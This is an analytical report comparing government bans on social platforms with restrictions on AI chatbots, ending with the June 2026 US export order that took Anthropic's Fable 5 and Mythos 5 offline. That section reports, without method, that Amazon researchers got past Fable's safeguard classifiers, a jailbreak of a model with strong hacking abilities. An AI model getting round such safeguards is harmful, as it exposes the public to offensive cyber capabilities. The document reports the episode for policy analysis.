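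In a court submission responding to a lawsuit, quoted in Internet Society's *Pakistan Says It Blocked Social Media Platform X Over ‘National Security’*, the ministry then cited security, public order and X's failure to follow government directives. By July it also complained that X had not registered in Pakistan or agreed to follow its law, according to JURIST's *Pakistan tells Sindh High Court its ban on X was legitimate* (2024). The ministry thus added a compliance rule to its defence of a ban that had begun in a political crisis.

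The ministry's most serious argument, reported in Nukta's *Pakistan justifies year-long ban on X, cites national security concerns*, was that foreign actors had used X to incite violence after the election. Incitement after a disputed vote can get people killed, and a short block might have been defensible with good evidence. But in March 2025 Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, was still describing the threats as unspecified, and it noted that many officials and ministries were using X themselves through VPNs. NDTV's *Pakistan High Court Orders Government To Restore X Within 1 Week* quotes the ministry's claim in court that defining "security" was the government's "sole prerogative", which, if accepted, would leave a judge nothing to review.

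Officials also said that the ban on X hardly affected free speech because more popular platforms remained open. This makes the ban look narrower but undermines the security argument, since foreign actors who wanted to incite Pakistanis could have reached far more of them on Facebook. But X was where journalists and Khan's supporters argued about the election.

Of the five bans, Pakistan's has the clearest signs of a pretext. It stayed in place for more than a year after the Sindh High Court ordered the ministry's letter withdrawn. *Pakistan has restored X access after a 15-month ban* dates the return of access to 7 May 2025, the day India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. Officials may understandably have wanted to put their case to the world, but a ministry that truly regarded X as a threat to national security would hardly have restored access that day.

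India's ban on Chinese apps also followed a crisis, though an international one. On 15 June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the Himalayan border. Two weeks later the electronics ministry blocked 59 apps, including TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users. It said it had received complaints that apps were sending users' data abroad without authorisation, and that this threatened India's sovereignty and security.

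The worry was reasonable, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work and Indian and Chinese troops had just fought. The United States later passed a law against TikTok on similar grounds. India also had a good legal basis. Section 69A lets the government block online content for reasons that include sovereignty and defence, and the Supreme Court had upheld it in 2015.

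But the rules under section 69A keep blocking orders confidential, and the ministry never published the technical evidence. The minister responsible called the ban a "digital strike", which sounds more like retaliation than data protection. Many Indian and American apps collected similar data, although China's government could not have compelled their owners to hand it over. There were also milder options. For example, the Indian army soon told soldiers, whose data mattered most to an enemy, to delete 89 apps from their phones.

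The government probably had mixed motives. If it mainly wanted to punish China, data security was a pretext, but not one for silencing critics at home, even though millions of Indians lost a place to publish.

The ministry issued the first ban as an interim order under an emergency procedure, then sent the companies questions. In January 2021 it declared their answers unsatisfactory and made the ban permanent. By then it had blocked more than 250 apps. When TikTok's website became reachable for some users in August 2025, the government denied having lifted the ban. But the fashion retailer Shein, one of the original 59, relaunched in 2025 through a licensing deal with an Indian company, Reliance, that keeps customers' data in India. A similar arrangement might have met the concern about TikTok's data years earlier.

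An emergency measure can last because nobody has to renew it. Officials risk blame if they lift it and something goes wrong, while users move to other apps and stop complaining. An end date changes this a little, because somebody must then decide to extend the measure. Albania banned TikTok for one year in March 2025, after one teenager killed another. Many measures have no such limit, and Rosson and Anthonio counted 75 shutdowns in 2025, including platform blocks, that were still running when 2026 began.

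### Russia: replacing foreign messengers

In August 2025 Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) gives the official reasons as scam calls and the recruitment of Russians for sabotage and terrorism. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regulator warns it could fully block WhatsApp* (2025) reported that in December the regulator threatened to block WhatsApp completely, saying people used it to organise terrorist acts and defraud citizens. The regulator carried out the threat in February 2026, this time citing breaches of Russian law, and slowed Telegram down. In April the authorities shut Telegram off too, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026).

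During the same months, the state was promoting Max, a messenger that the Russian internet company VK launched in March 2025. The government named it the national messenger in July, a month before the block on calls, and announced in September that every new phone must come with it installed. Schools and universities had to move their communications to Max. Human Rights Watch also reports that housing associations were threatened with heavy fines if they did not switch, and that some users could not log in to the state services portal without the app.

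Russia's case for restricting messaging apps is worth considering. Phone fraud is a huge problem there, and the central bank counted 27.5 billion roubles stolen from bank customers in 2024. The country is at war, and strangers have recruited Russians through messaging apps to set fire to railway equipment and army offices. The regulator first restricted calls, the function scammers rely on most, which was a milder step than blocking the apps. The Kremlin's spokesman said an agreement was possible if WhatsApp's owner, Meta, complied with the law, according to The Moscow Times' *WhatsApp Accuses Russian Government of Trying to Fully Block Platform* (2026). Any government might also prefer not to depend on a messenger that a foreign company can switch off.

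Most of the other signs suggest that the stated grounds were a pretext. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?*, describes how officials relied on Telegram for years, for announcements, propaganda and even battlefield coordinates, then changed their rhetoric "overnight" when VK launched Max. Scammers had been using Telegram throughout that time. It was also strange to offer WhatsApp the option of complying. The app's end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading users' messages, so it could not give them to the police without redesigning the product. Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026) notes that Max has no such encryption. Max's owner, VK, also runs the social network VKontakte, which, according to Kolomychenko, has given user data to the security services without a court order. VK denies that Max can be used to track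 people.

Russia used milder measures first, but they do not seem to have been a serious attempt to avoid harsher ones. A regulator mainly concerned with fraud would want to show how far losses had fallen after it blocked calls before it blocked messages too. In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that lets the security service order complete internet and phone shutdowns without court approval, which makes outside checks on such claims even less likely.

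The timing fits a desire for long-term control better than an election tactic, because a government worried only about the vote would have waited until after the parliamentary elections due in September 2026. The restrictions annoyed voters. *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, cites a state pollster's figures showing that Putin's approval fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, though prices, taxes and the war also contributed.

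Estimates differ on how far Max has replaced foreign messaging apps. Meduza's *Foreign messaging app audience in Russia grew 26%* (2026) cites the research company Mediascope, which found that Max had 86.2 million monthly users in June and Telegram had 75.7 million. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) cites the consultancy Digital Budget, which counts active users on Android phones. It found that Telegram's audience grew from 91 million to 114 million in the year to September, while WhatsApp's fell from 82 million to 57.9 million. WhatsApp clearly lost users and Max gained users, but many Russians kept using Telegram through VPNs. One interior designer told Reuters that she kept Max on a second phone because it felt safer there.

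Of the five countries, only Russia clearly replaced a foreign service with a domestic one by design. In India, several local video apps grew quickly after TikTok disappeared, but Instagram and YouTube, both American, took much of its audience. Brazilians who left X mostly went to other American networks, and neither Nepal nor Pakistan had an obvious domestic replacement ready. Outside the five, Rosson and Anthonio report that Iran has used shutdowns to push people onto national messaging apps. Commercial benefit alone is poor evidence of motive, since any ban helps somebody. Preparing the replacement before declaring the foreign service dangerous is stronger evidence.

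### Famous bans are not typical bans

Rosson and Anthonio counted 94 platform blocks in 40 countries in 2025, up from 77 in 37 countries in 2024 and 58 in 27 countries in 2023. Facebook was the most frequent target, with 31 blocks, followed by WhatsApp with 27. TikTok was blocked 16 times, up from six in 2023.

Part of the increase comes from old bans that Access Now counts again each year. Russia's ban on Facebook, for example, adds to the total every January without a new order. But old bans alone don't easily explain the rise from 27 countries to 40. In Access Now's count, a long list of platforms can be a single block. Nepal has only two entries for 2025, although its September order covered 26 services.

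The five bans in this comparison are a poor sample of those 94, and three of them began before 2025. Some are famous for unusual events, such as the fall of a government or a public fight with one of the world's richest men, while those in Nigeria, New Caledonia and Turkey are well known partly because they reached the courts. Papua New Guinea's two-day block of Facebook in March 2025 is much less well known. The police minister cited misinformation and pornography, and the block coincided with the prime minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case.

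Relying on well-known cases probably makes bans look more dishonest than they usually are, since journalists and campaigners focus most on bans they suspect have a hidden motive. It can also miss cases where government pressure worked. If a company deletes an opposition politician's account the day before a deadline, no ban follows and no tracker records one. The five cases can therefore show how a compliance rule becomes a ban, or how an emergency order becomes permanent, but not how often either happens. Estimating that would require a list of all the threats governments made to platforms, including those that worked.

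## Where governments have restricted AI tools

In March 2026 Russia's digital development ministry published a draft law that would have let the state ban foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government dropped the proposed power three months later, before anyone had lost access. Shutdown trackers do not record threats of this kind.

Outside the United States, governments began restricting chatbots in 2023, so the record is still short. The table covers the main cases but leaves out companies' own decisions, such as OpenAI's refusal to serve Russia and China. The last column lists which of the six signs (legal basis, evidence disclosed, timing, breadth, equal treatment and whether milder options were tried) look bad in each case.

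| Measure | Stated risk | Who lost access | Duration | Review available | Signs that look bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2023: ChatGPT | Misuse of personal data, no age check | Everyone in Italy | 4 weeks | Court appeal | Equal treatment, milder options |
| China, since August 2023: unregistered chatbots | National security, harmful content | The public in mainland China | More than three years so far | No independent court | Legal basis, breadth |
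| Italy, January 2025: DeepSeek | Misuse of personal data | Everyone in Italy | No end date | Court appeal | None strong |
| Turkey, July 2025: about 50 Grok posts | Insults, public order | Readers of those posts in Turkey | No end date | Objection to another criminal judge | Legal basis |
| Indonesia, January 2026: Grok | Sexual deepfakes | Everyone in Indonesia | 3 weeks | Administrative court | Breadth, milder options |
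| Malaysia, January 2026: Grok | Sexual deepfakes | Everyone in Malaysia | 12 days | High Court | Breadth |
| Russia, March 2026: draft power to ban foreign AI tools | Manipulation, discrimination | Nobody | Dropped in June | Public consultation | Evidence, breadth, equal treatment |
| China, June 2026: photo-answering in chatbots | Exam cheating | All users of that function | Exam hours | None | Legal basis |
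| Russia, September 2026: ChatGPT's website | None reported | Users in 27 regions | A few hours | None | Legal basis, evidence, timing |
| Sweden, October 2026: ChatGPT and Claude in the browser | Security of data processing | Government employees | Since 26 October | Workplace rule | None obvious |

### Russia's draft ban

The clause that mattered most to users, which Andrew Osborn quoted in a Reuters report, allowed the state to prohibit or restrict "cross-border artificial intelligence technologies" in cases set by law. The ministry said its rules would "help protect citizens from covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms".

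Parts of the draft did address those dangers. *Закон об ИИ в России*, a summary by the Russian law firm BGP Litigation, lists a requirement that developers remove features that could discriminate against people for their behaviour or personal characteristics. The draft also required operators to forbid the use of their systems to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses. Citizens could demand an explanation of an automated decision and a review involving a human. These rules applied to Russian companies too, and without the rest of the draft they might have looked like ordinary consumer protection.

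The power to ban foreign tools was poorly suited to preventing manipulation. Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer quoted by the state news agency RIA, explained that "cross-border" meant any foreign model that sent users' data to a developer outside Russia, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A Russian organisation could still run a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek on its own servers. A server's location doesn't affect whether a chatbot misleads its users, though it does determine who can read their conversations. A country at war has reason to worry about officers typing secrets into an American website, so the ministry could have made a respectable data-security argument for the power, but it chose to emphasise manipulation.

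RIA also reported that models with more than 500,000 daily users would have to store Russians' data in Russia for three years. Western companies have refused such demands before. Like Nepal's registration rule, the storage rule could have led to a ban without anyone showing that a chatbot had manipulated users.

Officials may nevertheless have meant what they said about manipulation, as they understood the word. In *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, argues that the draft followed from a security doctrine more than ten years old. After the mass protests of 2011, the Kremlin came to see Western values as a means of destabilising the regime, and its 2014 military doctrine listed attacks on "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a threat. In 2024 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin,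 said that ChatGPT and its Russian rival GigaChat had different understandings of good and evil.

If Varfolomeeva is right, "covert manipulation" was an official name for exposure to foreign views, and the drafters were sincere. The measure would still fail the human rights test, and at an earlier stage than most. States may restrict expression to protect morals, but the UN Human Rights Committee says such limits must not derive exclusively from a single tradition. But her evidence comes mainly from speeches and a military journal, and she concedes that doctrine rarely translates directly into coordinated action. Doctrine also does not explain why the government gave up the ban a month after her article appeared.

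### What stopped the ban

The ministry took comments on the draft from 18 March to 15 April, and more than 150 experts responded. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026) lists organisations they represented, including the state-controlled companies Rosneft (oil) and Rosseti (electricity grid), the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the Association of European Businesses. Participants warned of higher costs, slower product launches and the loss of advanced tools, for example in medical diagnosis. They most sharply criticised the rules for "sovereign" and "national" models, which originally had to be trained in Russia on Russian datasets. Rosneft called this technically unworkable, and three business groups said no model then operating in Russia met all the criteria.

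A presidential council on civil law also objected to Russia's draft AI law. It found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In June the government circulated a version with 13 articles instead of 21 and a new title about supporting AI. *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026), published in the newspaper Izvestia, reported that the government had dropped its plan to ban foreign models. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said businesses would remain free to choose their technology, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*. Experts told Izvestia that a ban would have disabled many existing Russian services built on open foreign models like DeepSeek. Dyakov had read the draft as exempting such models,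 but relying on one lawyer's interpretation would have been risky for companies with products built on them.

Russia's leading AI developers had the same problem. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) describe in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* how Yandex built one of its main models from Qwen's weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. T-Bank and the telecom company MTS also build on Qwen, and engineers at Sber, the state-controlled savings bank, modelled GigaChat's architecture on DeepSeek's.

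So no court held the state back. The most likely explanation is that a ban would have hurt companies the state owns or depends on, and that a published consultation let those companies object before officials had committed themselves. Russia had Max ready as a replacement when it blocked WhatsApp, but its AI industry could not do without foreign models. The timing and Grigorenko's appeal to business freedom support this explanation, although neither proves what ministers said to one another.

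This constraint protects companies much better than private users. The reported objections were about costs and technology, and hardly at all about a citizen's right to ask a foreign chatbot about the war. A later ban that cut off only private users might meet far less resistance.

The government also kept other ways of reaching a similar result. From March 2027 it can decide where only sovereign and national models are allowed. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), Thotahewage and Tarasenko, two lawyers at a Moscow firm, warn that the list may be longer. They add that sending personal data to a foreign model can break existing data rules. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the drafters left the regulation of cross-border models to later by-laws. But systems already running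 by March 2027 are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

The rewrite also removed much of what had matched the ministry's stated purpose, but kept the requirement to conform with traditional values. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe the March draft as covering individuals' rights and duties throughout the industry, whereas the final law deals with large models and state support for them. Labels on AI-generated content, a defence against deepfakes, went from mandatory to optional. A ministry worried mainly about manipulation would have fought hardest for the parts that were removed or weakened.

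### The values test

President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 26 July 2026. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, but the rules on favoured models begin on 1 March 2027. Those rules cover models with at least a billion parameters, a threshold low enough to include some models that can run on a home computer.

Russian companies must develop sovereign models entirely themselves, while national models may include foreign open-source parts. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, developers can get state support and access to state data. They may also train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the works are openly available, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

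The government's explanatory note, summarised by Interfax (2026), gives the aims as faster development, technological independence and the security of individuals, society and the state. Grigorenko said the point was to "mark" Russian AI in order to support it. Industrial policy is a believable motive for most of the law, and many governments subsidise their own technology companies. But officials handing out subsidies need to know who owns a model and where it runs, not how it answers questions about family life.

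Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to people, and that Russia must therefore control how its own models behave. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports his remark alongside draft testing rules, which the independent channel found on a government portal in late November. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would do the testing at public expense. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model through an API. The institute would then ask the model test questions and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges.

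These are still drafts, and the ministry has invited public comment, as CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) notes. The ministry would also publish the test questions, though no more than once a year. This is more open than a confidential blocking order. But the Association of European Businesses had already identified the main defect in April, which is that "the strong family" and "high moral ideals" are not legal categories. A developer cannot know in advance whether advising a woman to leave an unhappy marriage counts as an attack on the strong family, so the cautious choice is to train the model to avoid the subject.

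Russia's test of AI for spirituality and morality is voluntary, and a chatbot that hasn't passed it remains legal. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) describes passing as the way to get state support and public contracts. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that the four leading developers all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so few are likely to refuse the test. Russians will probably keep their domestic chatbots but get more carefully filtered answers, a change that no tracker of shutdowns or bans would record.

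Access to foreign chatbots therefore matters more, and it has become less reliable. On 6 September 2026, users in 27 Russian regions began reporting that ChatGPT was not working. According to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026), the technology site Comss tested five connections inside Russia. Each failed during encryption setup, before the request reached OpenAI, although other OpenAI addresses still opened. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that access returned within hours. The pattern looks like filtering inside Russian networks, and parliamentary elections were due that month. The outage could have been a trial run for a block or a mistake. As with most of the protest shutdowns, there is no official explanation to evaluate.

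A bigger loss of access came from an American company. In mid-November Anthropic, which had never officially offered Claude in Russia, barred employees of Russian-registered companies from using it, even abroad. Charter 97's *Почти 90% россиян остались без искусственного интеллекта* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 90% of Claude's Russian users may have faced restrictions. The estimate comes from a manager at MWS AI, a Russian AI company, and draws on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers. It deserves some caution because he works for a competitor. Still, the episode supports one official argument, that a country relying on foreign models can suddenly lose access to them.

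### China's licensing system

Russia offers rewards for approved models, but China requires approval before the public can use a model. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Companies and researchers that use a model only internally are exempt.

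The measures forbid discrimination and content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require providers to protect personal data and keep minors from becoming addicted to their services. To prepare for the assessment, developers follow a technical standard from February 2024. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Some of the harmless questions are about politics and history, so a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

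Eight of the 31 risks concern what the standard calls core socialist values. Most of the others, such as discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, are also familiar to safety teams in California. Because the same licensing process screens for both instructions for violence and criticism of the Communist Party, outsiders cannot tell which of the two led a regulator to hold back a chatbot. But the political rules are not a pretext, because the measures state them openly and they extend a censorship system that is much older than chatbots.

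Foreign models remain outside this system, partly because of their developers' choices. OpenAI closed its programming interface to users in mainland China in July 2024. Tech Edition, a technology news site, reported that around the same time the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, punished several website operators for offering ChatGPT without registration.

Demand moved to relay services, which buy access abroad and resell it in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a lively market in which community lists rank the larger relays by price and reliability, while small ones come and go. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, publicly warned about the risks of these "AI relay stations". MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets this as officials extending their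 scrutiny from developers to the services that connect users with them.

The ministry's concern is reasonable, because whoever runs a relay can read everything that passes through it, and a user whose trade secrets leak has no one to sue. But the danger exists largely because neither the Chinese government nor the American companies allow direct access. A regulator concerned only about stolen data could license and inspect relays. Still, a warning is much milder than a raid, and it may even help users if the authorities go no further.

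The exam locks of June 2026 are the narrowest Chinese restriction. Chatbot companies had imposed similar locks during the 2025 exams. It is still unclear whether officials ordered the locks, so their legal basis looks like a bigger problem than their breadth.

### Three governments and Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where its answers can appear in public. After xAI loosened Grok's instructions, the chatbot produced vulgar insults about Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara granted the prosecutors' request to restrict access, citing public order. The restriction covered about 50 posts, and Grok itself stayed available.

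This measure was narrow compared with the other cases, and its reason was stated openly, but the reason was itself a problem. Turkey punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that this special protection violates free expression. Prosecutors could rely on that law, which was written for human speakers, without arguing that AI was dangerous.

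Indonesia and Malaysia had a much stronger case for blocking Grok. Around New Year 2026, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to make them appear undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Its regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and found that the companies relied mainly on victims to report images. The Philippines soon blocked Grok too.

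Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks were too broad, because they cut off the whole Grok chatbot to stop its image function. But only xAI could remove that function alone. The blocks were also too narrow, because X, where many of the images circulated, stayed online, and users could get around them with a VPN. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X explained its changes in writing, but reserved the right to block Grok again.

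These are the clearest cases outside the United States of governments sincerely citing AI risk. The harm was plain to see, the authorities named a specific fault, and access returned once the company had addressed it. Neither government appears to have gained politically from the timing.

In Britain, which imposed no block, the communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated X while the government moved to make creating or sharing such images a priority offence under its online safety law. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, supported these steps and contrasted them with the internet blackout Iran had imposed after protests. Musk accused the British government of wanting to curb free speech. Britain's choice suggests that Indonesia and Malaysia had milder options, though X may have taken a regulator more seriously in a country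 where it has an office and substantial revenue. An investigation lasting months was also a slow remedy for a woman whose picture was already circulating.

### Data protection in Italy, and Sweden's office computers

Italy's restrictions came from its data protection authority, the Garante, which is independent of the government. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details ten days earlier. It also found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, which exposed children to unsuitable answers. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT throughout Italy.

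Italy's order against ChatGPT was an emergency measure, issued before OpenAI could defend itself. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same underlying technology, stayed open. Both facts could suggest a pretext, but Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini's public criticism of the decision as disproportionate suggests otherwise. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had also acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, two months earlier. In April it published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data for training, and a question about age.

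DeepSeek's case began similarly, when the Garante asked the Chinese company in January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. But DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer entirely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had similar concerns but received a more cooperative reply. It suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, let existing users keep using it, and allowed downloads again in late April after the company had made changes.

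How long these restrictions lasted depended largely on whether the company would comply, as with X in Brazil. The comparison also suggests that Italy could have stopped new downloads without cutting off existing users. The Garante might answer that existing users were the ones whose data was already in China.

Sweden's restriction on AI tools raises almost none of these problems. On 26 October 2026, the government barred its employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude because of security concerns over data processing, as Euronews reported in *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). Civil servants could still use ChatGPT at home, as could everyone else in Sweden, although headlines about a government "blocking ChatGPT" make the rule sound like a national ban. An employer may decide which software handles its documents, and the rule covers the people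 whose data most concern the state. India similarly told soldiers to delete apps, but only after it had banned TikTok for everyone.

### Older grounds dominate

Three of the ten measures in the table rest mainly on dangers specific to AI: the two Grok blocks and Russia's abandoned power to ban foreign tools. Six rest mainly on older grounds, namely data protection or data security in Italy and Sweden, insult in Turkey, and political control and exam fairness in China. No reason was reported for the September interruption of ChatGPT in Russia. Some cases partly fit both groups. Italy was concerned about children using ChatGPT, which is an AI risk in the ordinary sense, but its order rested on data protection law. China's rules cover some of the same dangers that Western developers test for.

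Ten cases chosen because they made the news are not enough to calculate a reliable percentage, and they probably leave out less publicized restrictions like the exam locks. All three measures based on AI dangers date from 2026, so the share of restrictions justified this way may be growing.

Governments have had little need to cite AI risks so far because older grounds already give them the powers they want. Turkey could use its insult law, and China could extend its censorship rules to a new product. Three measures did rely on AI dangers, and the Grok blocks among them ended within weeks. Russia's is the only one where the stated danger matched the proposed power so poorly as to suggest a pretext, and even there officials were soon talking openly about foreign values.

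## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and by that night nobody could use them. Officials said they feared that foreign military intelligence services would exploit the models' hacking abilities. The order probably affected more people than any other AI-risk measure, since Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the public model. Officials lifted the order less than three weeks later without publishing the technical evidence behind it.

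### From launch to restoration

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. Getting past such safeguards is called jailbreaking.

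On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, spoke of a "national security threat" and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5.21 p.m. it received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

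Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic's customers had a similar problem. A company with one foreign engineer could break the rule through any internal tool that passed the engineer's requests to Fable.

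On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of trusted partners and their foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to a copy of his letter cited in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

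Users abroad had no vote in the country that cut them off and little chance of a remedy there. A British member of parliament said hospitals in his country had been using Fable. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Russian officials had used much the same argument for their "sovereign" models, and the June order made that argument harder to dismiss.

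### How a private letter could do this

An export control requires a government licence to transfer specified goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most controls on products with both civilian and military uses.

Under the bureau's regulations, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, this counts as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Because of this rule, an order about exports could apply to people living in the United States, including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault.

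The bureau can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule, notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Speed and privacy make sense in those cases because a public warning would give the buyer time to stock up.

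Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The other is a regulation that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

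The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Officials could answer that a Chinese spy can pose as a customer in Canada, but a spy can also pose as an American, and the order did not require a licence for Americans.

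The order would have stayed in force until Commerce replaced or rescinded it. It also did not need approval from other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

Courts also have less room to intervene than usual. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires public notice of new rules and lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control act from most of that law, as a former official mentions in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*. Someone who objects to an export control can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave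 them or violated the Constitution, but will find it much harder to get a judge to consider a complaint that the evidence was poor.

### Is a question from Canada an export?

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. If this kind of access is not an export, the Commerce Department had no power to stop it with an export control, however dangerous the model was.

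The government's own record supports the lawyer in Toronto. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not already cover it.

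Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing it to its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It is hard to see why access to a chatbot should be treated differently because someone could laboriously copy its abilities.

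Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This avoids the problem that users never receive the model itself, because they do receive the answer. But the theory would cover only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

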